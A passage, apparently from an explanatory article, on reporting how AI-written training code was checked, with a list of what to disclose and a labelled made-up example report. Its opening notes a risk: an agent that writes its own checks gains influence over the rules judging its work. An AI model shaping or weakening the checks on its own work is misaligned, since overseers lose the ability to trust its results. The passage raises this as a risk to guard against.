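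Wen and colleagues' next step towards full automation is to have the agent propose and test new checks itself. That would extend coverage faster but also give the agent some influence over the rules used to judge its work, so hidden faults chosen by people would matter more.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a setup from its score and a statement that the team tested the code. A useful report should include:

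- the specification, including how the loss weights tokens or answers
- the exact versions of the code, libraries, data and starting model
- each check's reference, tolerance and measured noise
- the settings that the checks covered and those that the final run used
- the injected faults, and which ones the checks missed
- every seed and attempt, including abandoned runs
- the checks that failed, gave no clear result or were never run
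- who or what wrote the code, the tests and the expected values

This can fit in a paragraph. A made-up example for a fine-tuned model might read:

> Every answer token, including the end marker, has equal weight in the loss. Tokens and labels matched the official template for all 40,000 examples. On 8 processors, the gradients for one step differed from those of the published model code by 2.1%. Our limit was 4%, four times the measured noise. This check caught 27 of 30 injected faults. The other three changed the gradients by less than 4%. We trained with five seeds and report all five. The runs used 64 processors, and two runs resumed from a checkpoint, which we did not test. An AI model wrote the training code. One of us worked out the expected losses by hand before reading the code.

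On this evidence, a reader could reasonably accept the data and the gradients on 8 processors as correct. The reader would also know to ask for a comparison on 64 processors and for the optimizer's state before and after the two restarts.
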